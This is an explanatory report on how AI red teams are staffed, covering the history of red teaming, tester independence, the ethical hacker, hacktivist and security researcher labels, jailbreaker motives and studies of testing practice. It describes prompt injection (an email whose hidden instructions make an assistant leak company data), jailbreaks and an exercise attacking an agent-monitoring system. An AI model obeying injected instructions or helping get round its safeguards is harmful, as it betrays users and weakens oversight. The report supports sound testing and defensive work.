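# Staffing AI red teams with ethical hackers, hacktivists and security researchers

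## What a red team does for an AI system

A red team is a group of people who attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its flaws. Armies used the method first, and computer security later adopted it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the companies that build large AI models have made red teaming one of their main checks before a launch. Their testers include salaried engineers, hackers, doctors and linguists, and the mix affects which flaws they find.

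Most exercises on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) have followed the same four steps, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system and asks them to provoke undesirable behaviour. Someone then analyses the record so that the developer can correct the behaviour and test later models for it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the exercise is only a performance unless developers track each finding, rank it by risk, make any necessary repairs and check that these have caused no new problems.

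### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, a board game by Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. Majumdar and colleagues trace the idea from there to the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose Cold War military simulations for the US government used red for the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, whose job was more to challenge their own side's assumptions than to play the enemy.

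In computer security, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, pioneered teams in the 1980s that attacked classified systems as an intruder would. By the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" for similar work. Many of the people with the right skills were hackers, whom governments and the press had treated as criminals. Singh and colleagues describe how a good number of them moved into paid security work. In 1998 the US Senate asked L0pht, a hacker collective, to testify on why computer security needed strengthening. But hackers never became a single profession. Some attack systems by agreement and for pay, some to produce knowledge, and some for a political cause.

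AI red teaming is older than ChatGPT. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, some of which AI red teams had demonstrated. But few people outside the military and computer security knew the term until chatbots reached the public. At the 2023 meeting of DEF CON, a large hacking conference, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading language models produce harmful content (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*).

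President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Under the order's wording, this testing often takes place in controlled conditions with the developer's cooperation, and is mostly done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. The flaws they look for include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group, pointed out that this definition departs far from the usual security sense of the term, because it is not limited to security and does not strictly require anyone to imitate an attacker.

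President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, as he later notified Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Under the order he signed in June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the federal government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Although the 2023 wording no longer has legal force, Majumdar and colleagues use a near copy of it as their working definition. Its breadth is a reason to be careful with any claim that a company has "red-teamed" a product, because the term covers both a break-in attempt by security professionals and an afternoon in which employees typed rude questions into a chatbot.

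### How testing an AI model differs from testing software

An attack on a language model can be a sentence in plain English, or in any other language the model handles, whereas an attack on ordinary software usually takes some knowledge of code. The most common form of AI red teaming is what Singh and colleagues call interactive prompting, in which the tester types a request, reads the reply and adapts the next request to it. The DEF CON organisers could therefore admit novices and even children with no programming knowledge. This means there are far more possible testers than security engineers, and ordinary users can find serious flaws by accident.

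Repetition also matters more for AI systems than for conventional programs. The same input can produce different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance, so a single run cannot verify a system, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains. If a request draws out a forbidden answer one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95 percent chance of missing the failure, and needs 59 independent tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Red teams therefore often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, where a software tester might report only that a bug exists. An update to the model can make that rate out of date.

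The hardest difference is that people may disagree about whether an output is a flaw. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, compares red teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault, where success is obvious because the door opens. Much AI output can't be judged so clearly. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of multi-racial German soldiers of the Nazi era. Singh and colleagues attribute them to a hidden correction that added terms for diversity to users' requests, so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not show only white men. The correction for one flaw had produced another, and people argued publicly, in part, about which was worse. Gillespie and colleagues observe that the major AI companies seldom discuss how they decide what counts as harmful, or whether their own teams are the right people to judge.

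Before testing, a red team usually writes a threat model, which describes the system, its likely weaknesses and the people and circumstances involved. The threat model sets out which tests are allowed and what will count as a failure. The team still needs judgement to assess the system's replies, and software is of limited help. Of 23 red-teaming resources that CSET surveyed, 18 could run tests directly on a target. More than half of those 18 used another AI system to score the replies, and the survey found none that explicitly provided for human scoring. AI scorers make mistakes and have biases, so someone who understands the subject has to read a good share of the transcripts.

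### Security and safety, model and product

A security flaw lets someone take data or use a system's tools without authorization. A safety flaw causes harm through the system's own output or behaviour, such as false, biased or dangerous content, whether or not anyone attacked it. In CSET's example of a security flaw, a company's AI assistant can read and send email and see private files. An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the assistant follows them and leaks the company's data. In its example of a safety flaw, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to a user who trusts it and may be fined as a result. In a real case of this second kind of harm, Air Canada was held liable in 2024 for an incorrect claim made by its customer-support chatbot.

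The email case is an example of prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as a forbidden request placed inside a story. The two terms are often confused, but the user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in prompt injection. Some writers use "prompt injection" more loosely, for any input that makes a model disregard its earlier instructions.

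Some people don't consider safety testing to be red teaming. A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people in his field object to calling work on fairness, transparency and ethics by that name, saying "that's not really red-teaming". In practice, though, the term is now used more broadly. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, counts searches for cyber vulnerabilities, audits for discriminatory performance and tests for harmful outputs as parts of the same activity. For staffing, the dispute matters mainly as a warning that someone trained for one of these jobs may have no preparation for the others.

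A model also differs from the product built on it. The model turns inputs into outputs, while the product adds standing instructions, filters, stored data, connections to other software and a particular set of users. The stolen-email attack needs an assistant with access to a mailbox, so a test of the model alone could miss it. The stakes also depend on how the model is used. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a company that uses one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, where only the screening may warrant an outside evaluation. They say a finding about one version or setting should not automatically be applied to another.

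Majumdar and colleagues criticize most AI red teaming for testing only the model, and they propose a system-level exercise with seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. Conventional cyber red teaming has a gap too. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review in which no paper recorded a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. It also urges AI red teams to test the non-AI parts of a product.

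Two older practices from computer security, penetration tests and bug bounties, often appear alongside red teaming. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system, usually within a fixed period, and it produces a list of the holes the testers found. A red team in the security sense has more freedom. It pursues a goal, such as stealing particular records, by any route a real adversary might take, including deceiving staff or entering a building, and the exercise also shows whether the defenders notice. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid flaw that someone reports. Google, Facebook and other firms had made bounties standard by the early 2010s. Bounties are hard to apply to AI safety because the sponsor must first decide what counts as a valid flaw.

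### Internal, external and independent testers

An internal tester is an employee of the organisation that builds or deploys the AI system. An external tester is anyone else who tests by invitation, under contract, or through a contest or bounty. An independent tester is an external tester whose pay, access and right to publish do not depend on the developer. People who test without any agreement belong to none of these groups.

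Internal teams do the core testing at the large developers. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and outsiders then confirm those results or supply expertise the company lacks. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, objected in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

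Bringing in outsiders answers only part of that objection, because the developer can still control everything except who does the testing. Kalkar and colleagues note that external evaluators typically get access because a company has chosen to admit them or has commissioned and paid them, and in both cases the company controls the terms. Developers have reportedly withheld details of their models and demanded very short turnaround times. Testers can also have less visible financial ties to a developer. Many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which recommends that nobody lead an audit of a company in which they own equity.

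A tester's location is a poor guide to their independence. Most outside evaluators work remotely, through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. In March 2026, however, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The tester was still external, because METR was the employer. But METR needed Anthropic's consent to do the work, so its access was not fully independent, however freely its employee judged the results. Hardly anyone who tests an unreleased model would meet such a strict standard, so it is more useful to treat independence as a matter of degree.

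People can take part in a test without having authority over it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examine a 2025 exercise on AI agents by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, prepared test data in Kiswahili and received credit as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of the Kenyan institute running the models itself. According to Adan and colleagues, independent evaluators need the freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and funds. They also need the practical means to run and repeat the tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so.

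Regulators have begun to write the distinction into their rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", and an Illinois law of July 2026 will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists proposals that go further to reduce developers' control over auditors: pooled or public funding, regulators who assign auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

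## How ethical hackers, hacktivists and security researchers differ

The three usual labels for hackers depend on different facts about a person, not on who employs them. An ethical hacker has permission to attack a system and stays within agreed limits, usually for pay. A hacktivist breaks or exposes systems to advance a political or social cause, with or without permission. A security researcher studies systems to learn about their flaws, usually for a report or publication.

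One person can fit two of these labels, because "ethical hacker" refers to permission, "hacktivist" to motive and "security researcher" to what the work produces. A consultant who breaks into a bank's network under contract, and later presents the technique at a conference with the bank's consent, is both an ethical hacker and a security researcher. A campaigner who studies a government's censorship software and publishes its weaknesses is both a hacktivist and a security researcher. People also move between labels during their careers.

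### Permission and the ethical hacker

The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *The Evolution of Ethical Hacking* credits John Patrick, a vice-president at IBM, with coining "ethical hacking" in 1995. Press reports from the following years confirm that IBM sold a service under that name, but not that Patrick was the first to use it. A Reuters report of March 1998, *IBM hackers trying to help*, described a team of about ten specialists, half in New York and half in Zurich. They broke into companies' networks with permission, watched how the companies responded and recommended repairs. The team had more than 100 clients. In eWEEK's *Big Blue Hacker for Hire* (2001), Patrick described the offer: "We will break into their company for a fee".

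Charles Palmer, who led the team, defined hacking in CNN's *'Hacking is a felony'* as the unauthorised use of computers and networks, which is a crime in most countries. He said the "key difference" was that an ethical hacker has authorisation to probe the target. He also insisted that testers be trustworthy, writing in a 2001 paper quoted in DTI Techs' *Ethical hackers are trustworthy* that the tester often holds the "keys to the company" and must keep tight control of anything an attacker could misuse. At the time of the Reuters report, his team had hired no "reformed" hackers.

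Other firms were less strict. The firewall engineer Marcus Ranum (2000) complained that a "distressingly large number" of security professionals had started out as "black hats", meaning hackers who break in illegally. He had once believed they changed sides because they saw they were wrong, but he came to think they had found a way to earn a great deal of money for doing much the same things as before. This is a fair objection to the word "ethical", because permission makes a break-in lawful but is no evidence of the hacker's character. An employer has to check that separately.

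### Motive and the hacktivist

The Cult of the Dead Cow usually gets the credit for the word "hacktivism". The hacker group began in Texas in 1984, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Hacktivism* (2024). Oxblood Ruffin, a member, said in a paper he presented at Yale Law School in 2004 that another member, Omega, coined the word in 1996. Omega used it to mean hacking for political purposes, at first more or less as a joke.

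But the word had already appeared in print in November 1995, in an article by Jason Sack in the magazine InfoNation about *Fresh Kill*, a film by the artist Shu Lea Cheang. Sack used "hacktivism" for the film's mixture of "low-fi activism and hacker mentality". Jericho (2014) published scans of the article in *On the origins of the term ‘Hacktivism’*. Jericho adds that Ruffin's interviewers have reported different dates for Omega's coinage, and that Ruffin has apparently never released the email in which Omega used the word. The scans show that Sack used it in print first, though Omega may still have come up with it independently.

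People disagree about who coined "hacktivism" and about what it covers, and the second question matters more to a developer. Ruffin narrowed the meaning to "using technology to improve human rights across electronic media". He started from Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. Hacktivismo, a group he organised, wrote software to get round internet censorship in China and elsewhere. One of its programs, Camera/Shy, hid banned material inside innocuous web pages.

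Ruffin ruled out defacing websites, which he argued violates the publisher's freedom of expression. He also ruled out denial-of-service attacks, which make a server unable to provide information. He compared them to shouting down a speaker at a town hall meeting, and they are also a crime. He drew up these rules after a dispute over Legions of the Underground, an American group that had declared "cyberwar" on Iraq and China because of human rights abuses and was preparing to attack networks in Iraq. The Cult of the Dead Cow, L0pht, Germany's Chaos Computer Club and others publicly objected that disabling a country's networks does not improve its access to information. Legions of the Underground called off the attack.

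This narrower definition still allows for breaking the law. Ruffin writes admiringly of the Hong Kong Blondes, a group of about forty who, by his account, often hacked into Chinese networks, presumably without permission. He objects mainly to silencing people. Everyday usage is even looser. An archived Wikipedia article calls the term controversial and says it can also mean malicious and destructive activism. Ruffin thought that many of the people the press called hacktivists were "low-rent computer criminals". Because nobody has the authority to settle the definition, a developer who hears that hacktivists have attacked its model learns something about their motive but very little about their methods.

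### Knowledge and the security researcher

In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman trace the modern security researcher to Bugtraq, a public mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993. Until then, people who found a flaw could report it to the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which might remove details before issuing a vague advisory. Bugtraq published the details at once. Its supporters believed in "full disclosure", the view that discussing vulnerabilities openly is the best way to deal with them. People with NASA and university addresses debated on the list with hackers who used pseudonyms. Contributors could earn trust by describing a flaw well, whatever their background.

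Opponents replied that full disclosure helped attackers and that using it to pressure software companies amounted to extortion. Chasin began moderating Bugtraq in June 1995 because of the noise, and moderation later also kept out material such as credit card numbers.

Hackers treated Microsoft the most harshly. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Most of the security community thought the tool exploited a flaw, but Microsoft denied it. The Cult of the Dead Cow joined the campaign against Microsoft by releasing Back Orifice, a program that could easily take control of Windows computers. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company was hiring hackers, including Window Snyder from the Boston hacker scene, who set up a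 conference that brought more hackers into the company. A member of L0pht described the new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". The hackers Microsoft hired had the same skills as before, but they now had permission to use them, a salary and an employer's secrets to protect.

Hackers also describe themselves as white, gray or black hats. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, explain that the colours express how willing someone is to work inside or outside the law. Ethical hackers are white hats by definition, but hacktivists and security researchers can be any of the three. Gray hats are the hardest to judge because some break in uninvited to help the owner. Falk, in *Gray Hat Hacking*, judges the practice wrong under each of three ethical theories, arguing that gray hats justify themselves with uninformed opinions about the organisation they claim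 to protect.

### The three labels compared

Most entries in the table describe what is usual, and nearly all have exceptions. The only essential features are permission for ethical hackers, motive for hacktivists, and output for security researchers.

| | Ethical hacker | Hacktivist | Security researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Always has it, within agreed limits | Sometimes has it, often does not | Sometimes has it; may study public products without asking |
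| Motive | Usually pay; any other motive is possible | A political or social cause | Knowledge of flaws, often mixed with career, reputation or concern for users |
| Pay | Salary or fee from the system's owner | Usually none | Salary, grant or bounty, or none |
| Duty of secrecy | Strong, normally under a contract | Usually none that the person has accepted | Depends on any terms accepted; many report privately before publishing |
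| Usual output | Private report to the owner | Public exposure, a protest or a free tool | Paper, talk, public advisory or flaw report |
| Main risk to the developer | Misuse or leak of privileged access | Disruption, or publicity before a fix exists | Publication at a time the developer does not control |

The strong duty of secrecy also limits what the public learns. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees who test their own company's models may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaking corporate norms or a non-disclosure agreement. If a developer hires only discreet testers, outsiders will have little evidence of what the testers found.

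### What motivates people who attack language models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, the fullest study of these motives, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included Microsoft and Google staff, professors, students, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not, but only four agreed to take part.

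The interviews took place by video call and lasted almost an hour on average. The researchers asked people what they called their activity, why they did it and how they judged the results, and invited them to attack a model on screen while thinking aloud. They analyzed the interviews using grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the data instead of testing a prior hypothesis. They attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages and grouped the tags into categories. One interviewee joined the analysis because the researchers valued his knowledge. They give only rough proportions because they did not set out to produce statistics. "Most" means more than 14 of the 28 interviewees, "many" means 7 to 13, and "some" means 4 to 6.

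Most participants attacked models in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Curiosity was another strong motive, and one man described spending an hour or two on a question he had not meant to pursue. Many also worried about what could happen if nobody tested these systems publicly. Some had a professional reason, because they worked on a company's red team or studied security or language processing, and one admitted he hoped somebody would hire him to do this. Many valued the credit they got for a good post on social media.

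Their concerns did not always match those of the companies. Several doubted that offensive language, which had attracted most of the press coverage, was the most serious problem. They more often raised misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of subverting any system that relies on ordinary language. Volunteers like these choose their own targets, so a developer can't assume they will test thoroughly for racist output.

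Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, partly because of whom they chose to interview. They looked for people who shared their jailbreaks openly, so someone who sold jailbreaks to fraudsters would not have been in the sample. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to a crime. The study dates from a time when formal red teams for language models barely existed. Jailbreaking has since become a competitive trade with freelancers and specialised firms, and pay may now be a stronger motive.

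People with different labels were already learning from each other in these first weeks. One professional team started with a method from academic research, then went back to what one member said "literally every Twitter user" had been doing. Professional red teamers from different employers also shared an invitation-only Slack channel. A salaried tester and a hobbyist may therefore use the same techniques but have different obligations.

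### Where real testers fit

Google calls its AI Red Team "the ethical hackers making AI safer". Gillespie and colleagues read this as a nod to the white-hat hackers for hire of computer security. The term fits because the staff have permission and a salary, but its meaning has shifted. IBM's ethical hackers were outsiders invited in by a client, whereas Google's work for the company whose products they attack. Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president, called them "friendly hackers" in an interview with his colleague Phil Venables. Neither name indicates how much they know about AI. In Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team* (2023), the head of the company's red teams said that people who can both break into systems and poison models are hard to find, so Google pairs hackers with machine-learning specialists.

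Valen Tagliabue came to the work from psychology. The Greek newspaper To Vima, drawing on an interview he gave the Guardian, reports that he won HackAPrompt, a public jailbreaking contest that about 30,000 people entered. He spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic to explore the limits of its model Claude, and on some days he tries to extract personal data from a medical chatbot. He is an ethical hacker when he works with a developer's agreement and reports his findings to that developer, though his training differs greatly from that of Palmer's team. He now spends a growing share of his time researching how models arrive at their answers, which makes him a researcher as well.

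David McCarthy is harder to classify. He runs a group of almost 9,000 jailbreakers who share and discuss techniques, and he spends most of his time trying to break models from Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI. He objects to the filters developers put on their models. To Vima mentions no agreement between him and those companies. Without one, he is an uninvited tester and not an ethical hacker in Palmer's sense, however good his intentions.

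Permission is a less clear test for a chatbot than for a company's network. Anyone with an account may type requests, so a jailbreaker has not necessarily entered a system without authorisation, but they do not have the developer's agreement to seek forbidden output. One person whom Inie and colleagues interviewed defined red teaming as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. Whether the law protects such testing is a separate question.

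Leon Derczynski, the third author of the interview study, is a clear example of a security researcher. He and his co-authors published 12 strategies and 35 techniques for attacking language models, which any developer or attacker can read. The label "researcher" describes the work he produces, so it doesn't imply that he is independent. The paper lists him at both the IT University of Copenhagen and Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use.

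### Whether people who jailbreak on principle are hacktivists

Writers on AI testing seldom call the testers hacktivists. When Inie and colleagues asked people to name their activity, six said "prompt engineering", four said "red teaming" and four said "prompt injection". Other answers ranged from "fairness evaluation" to "alchemy" and "spellcasting", but the paper does not list "hacktivism". To Vima refers to hackers and "good" jailbreakers. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* follows Google in calling the company's own testers "ethical hackers", even though the risks it describes include inaccuracy, bias and toxic language as well as leaked data. Google's published account of its red team includes hacktivists, along with hostile states, among the adversaries that the team imitates.

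The word "hacktivist" could still be accurate, even though it is rarely used. Under Omega's broad meaning, hacking for political purposes, a jailbreaker qualifies if the jailbreak serves their cause. One interviewee in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* fits this definition well. He wanted to stop the public from believing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could keep more powerful models under control, so he publicised jailbreaks to show how easily the safeguards failed. Most of the examples he collected came from other people. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who publishes ways round the safeguards of new models and campaigns against such restrictions, also fits.

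McCarthy probably qualifies too, since he objects to filters and runs a group where people learn to defeat them. But he also says he loves jailbreaking and is obsessed with it, which sounds much like the curiosity and fun that Inie and colleagues found. The thousands of members of his group may have no common cause, and some may only want a model to write something it would otherwise refuse.

Ruffin's narrower definition is harder to meet. A jailbreak does resemble the programs that Hacktivismo wrote, because both get a user past a filter somebody else imposed. A jailbreak in a private chat also defaces nothing and leaves the service running for everyone else, so it breaks neither of his rules on tactics. But state censorship keeps people from reading what others have chosen to publish, whereas a model's filter limits what a company's own product will write. Ruffin rejected defacement because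 publishers have a right to decide what appears on their own sites, and a developer could make the same argument about its model. A jailbreaker would need to show that a particular filter withholds information people have a right to receive. This is much easier to argue for a filter that blocks criticism of a government than for one that blocks instructions for making a weapon.

Hacktivists can do paid testing without giving up their cause. A jailbreaker who opposes filters, for example, becomes an ethical hacker for the length of the job if they sign a contract and keep to its limits. But the contract may forbid the publicity that the cause depends on, which makes it harder for the developer to hire them.

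## Choosing testers to fit the risks

Labels such as ethical hacker, hacktivist and security researcher give an organiser little idea of which flaws a person will find. The organiser therefore starts by listing who could be harmed, who or what could cause the harm and by what route, and then looks for people able to find each harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, notes that a red team's composition and instructions can significantly change the results, including the range of risks the test covers. It also warns that a risk may be serious even if the team found no sign of it.

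### OpenAI's procedure for composing a group

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company assembles its groups of outside testers. Before choosing anyone, OpenAI writes a threat model based on early test results that suggest new capabilities, subjects on which earlier models broke the company's content rules, the relevant context and the uses it expects. Ideally, it then asks a version of the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" for each area of testing.

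Different answers call for different testers. Under "bias and fairness", the paper covers whether a model treats people differently by race or religion when it helps to decide on hiring, school places or credit. Someone who has worked on discrimination cases could test that. Under "tool use", it covers where access to other software creates new risks, for example by letting a model make purchases or financial transactions. Testing that calls for someone who knows payment systems.

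OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they know how the company built the model and see the early results. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that outside testers then refine or widen those priorities. But if no employee thinks of a harm, the company may not invite anyone who could recognise it. A developer can reduce that risk by showing its priorities to a few outsiders before it picks the team.

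Ahmad and colleagues name six axes along which the ideal group may vary: professional background, education level, gender, age, geographic location and languages spoken. They give no rule for weighing one against another. Even two categories per axis make 64 combinations, which a team of a dozen can't cover, so recruiters have to use the threat model to decide which axes matter most.

OpenAI had quite different priorities for testing GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. For GPT-4, a language model, they included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, the company was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias in how the images represented people. A chemist would be valuable for testing GPT-4 but of little use for testing DALL-E 3, where a member of a group that the images caricature might notice the problem at once.

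Not every problem that testers found was among the priorities. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its handling of misleading images, as well as jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit pictures, and images of self-harm. This is a good reason to leave testers some time to follow their own ideas. Ahmad and colleagues add that people are most useful where no reliable automated test exists yet, so a developer with a good benchmark for one risk can assign its testers to another.

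### What security training contributes and what it misses

The best evidence on security testers is a systematic review, cited in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, in which no paper described a cyber red team attacking an AI component. It compared 69 papers on cyber red teams with 99 on AI red teams and noted which stages of an exercise each paper mentioned. The cyber papers covered more of the stages. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none mentioned pre-engagement work (agreeing the scope and rules), scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software.

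These figures cover only what people reported, so a team that scanned a system but left this out of its paper would count as not having scanned it. Even so, the gap supports the earlier warning that training for one kind of test may not prepare people for another.

Security testers learn to start by describing a specific adversary's goals, resources and habits. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* cites criticism that jailbreak researchers often skip this step, for example when they work hard to extract text that anyone could find with a web search.

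However, cyber red teams have gaps in their training. They traditionally look for harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation, and may not think to check whether a chatbot worsens a user's mental health. They are also used to flaws that a small code change can fix, but many known weaknesses of AI models can't be fully fixed. The paper advises cyber teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists about whether a model gives users help with weapons.

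It also proposes merging the two kinds of team. Opponents think cybersecurity's rules could stifle a young field with different problems. A developer can staff a test without settling that argument by putting both kinds of tester on the same product. Equipping them for the right threat matters more. CSET extends its bank-vault comparison to say that a bank should give its red team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, and personnel files if it fears a con artist.

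### Domain experts and native speakers

Domain experts can tell whether an answer is right and whether it is dangerous. Scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could design procedures for biological experiments and how the models handled laboratory safety. A layperson could not tell whether such a procedure would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect that testers will need more knowledge to judge the output of more capable models.

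Experts such as doctors or lawyers may give up when a model refuses, without learning that a different wording would have worked. Pairing them with someone who knows how to get round refusals helps. Automated tools can also extend the experts' work. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* wanted experts from many fields to write the first test problems, which developers could then use to train such tools.

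Native speakers who know a region's politics and culture can catch an insult or a political slur that a dictionary would miss. Ahmad and colleagues count this regional knowledge as a form of expertise. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, the variety of voices and accents in the testers' data helped the company build checks of how well the model performed for different speakers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that the usual framing of red teaming sidelines harms such as racial stereotypes, the marginalisation of dialects and the exclusion of non-Western ways of knowing.

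One native speaker can't represent everyone who shares the language. A graduate from the capital may never have heard a rural customer's dialect, and may know nothing about security or fraud. Majumdar and colleagues recommend "multifunctional teams" that look at how technical and social factors interact, which in practice means linguists and hackers should see each other's findings.

### What untrained crowdworkers found for Anthropic

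Before expert teams became common, Anthropic recruited testers without knowing what expertise they had. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 testers in the United States. Of these, 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 from the freelance site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 an attack, and the Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

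The researchers asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of possible topics. After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They did not know which of several models they were attacking.

They produced 38,961 attacks, which drew out replies ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical content. This gave the researchers enough data to compare models as well as collect flaws. A handful of experts could hardly have supplied enough attempts for that. In the comparison, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend.

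The crowd was less varied than its size suggests. About 50 people made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Of the 115 who answered a survey about themselves, 94 were white, none was under 25 and only two were 65 or older. The data were anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether people of different backgrounds found different flaws. The study therefore can't show whether OpenAI's axes of gender, age and education make a difference.

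Ganguli and colleagues give a hint of what the crowd missed when they compare their results with those of the experts who tested DALL-E 2, an earlier OpenAI image generator. The experts' categories of harm included copyright and trademarks, which Ganguli and colleagues neither uncovered nor considered in their crowdworker study. The comparison is loose because one system made pictures and the other wrote text. Models have also changed since 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues note that more robust ones may take more effort to jailbreak. Untrained testers are still a cheap way to learn how a system responds to ordinary people, but a developer who wants variety should cap the number of attacks per person.

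### How instructions shape what testers find

Two equally skilled teams may get different results if their instructions differ. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on AI red teaming, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They identified thirteen ways the exercises varied, including the length of the instructions, the use of examples and whether anyone had defined harm.

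They then ran an experiment with AI models in place of human testers. They started with real instructions from five exercises for people, including the text that Anthropic gave its crowdworkers in 2022. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For bodily harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison.

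The same language model wrote 100 attacks for each set, and an automated procedure refined them. The researchers tried every attack on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable replies. Another AI model judged which attacks had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
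| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of narrower instructions varied with the kind of harm. They lowered the success rate for bodily harm from 14.6 to 12.5 percent, and for harm to autonomy from 19.2 to 15.3 percent. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent at the middle level, then rose to 22.7 percent at the narrowest. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow target helps the attacker to focus, unless the model has strong safeguards in that area or the target leaves too little room to search. Changing the kind of harm named typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target.

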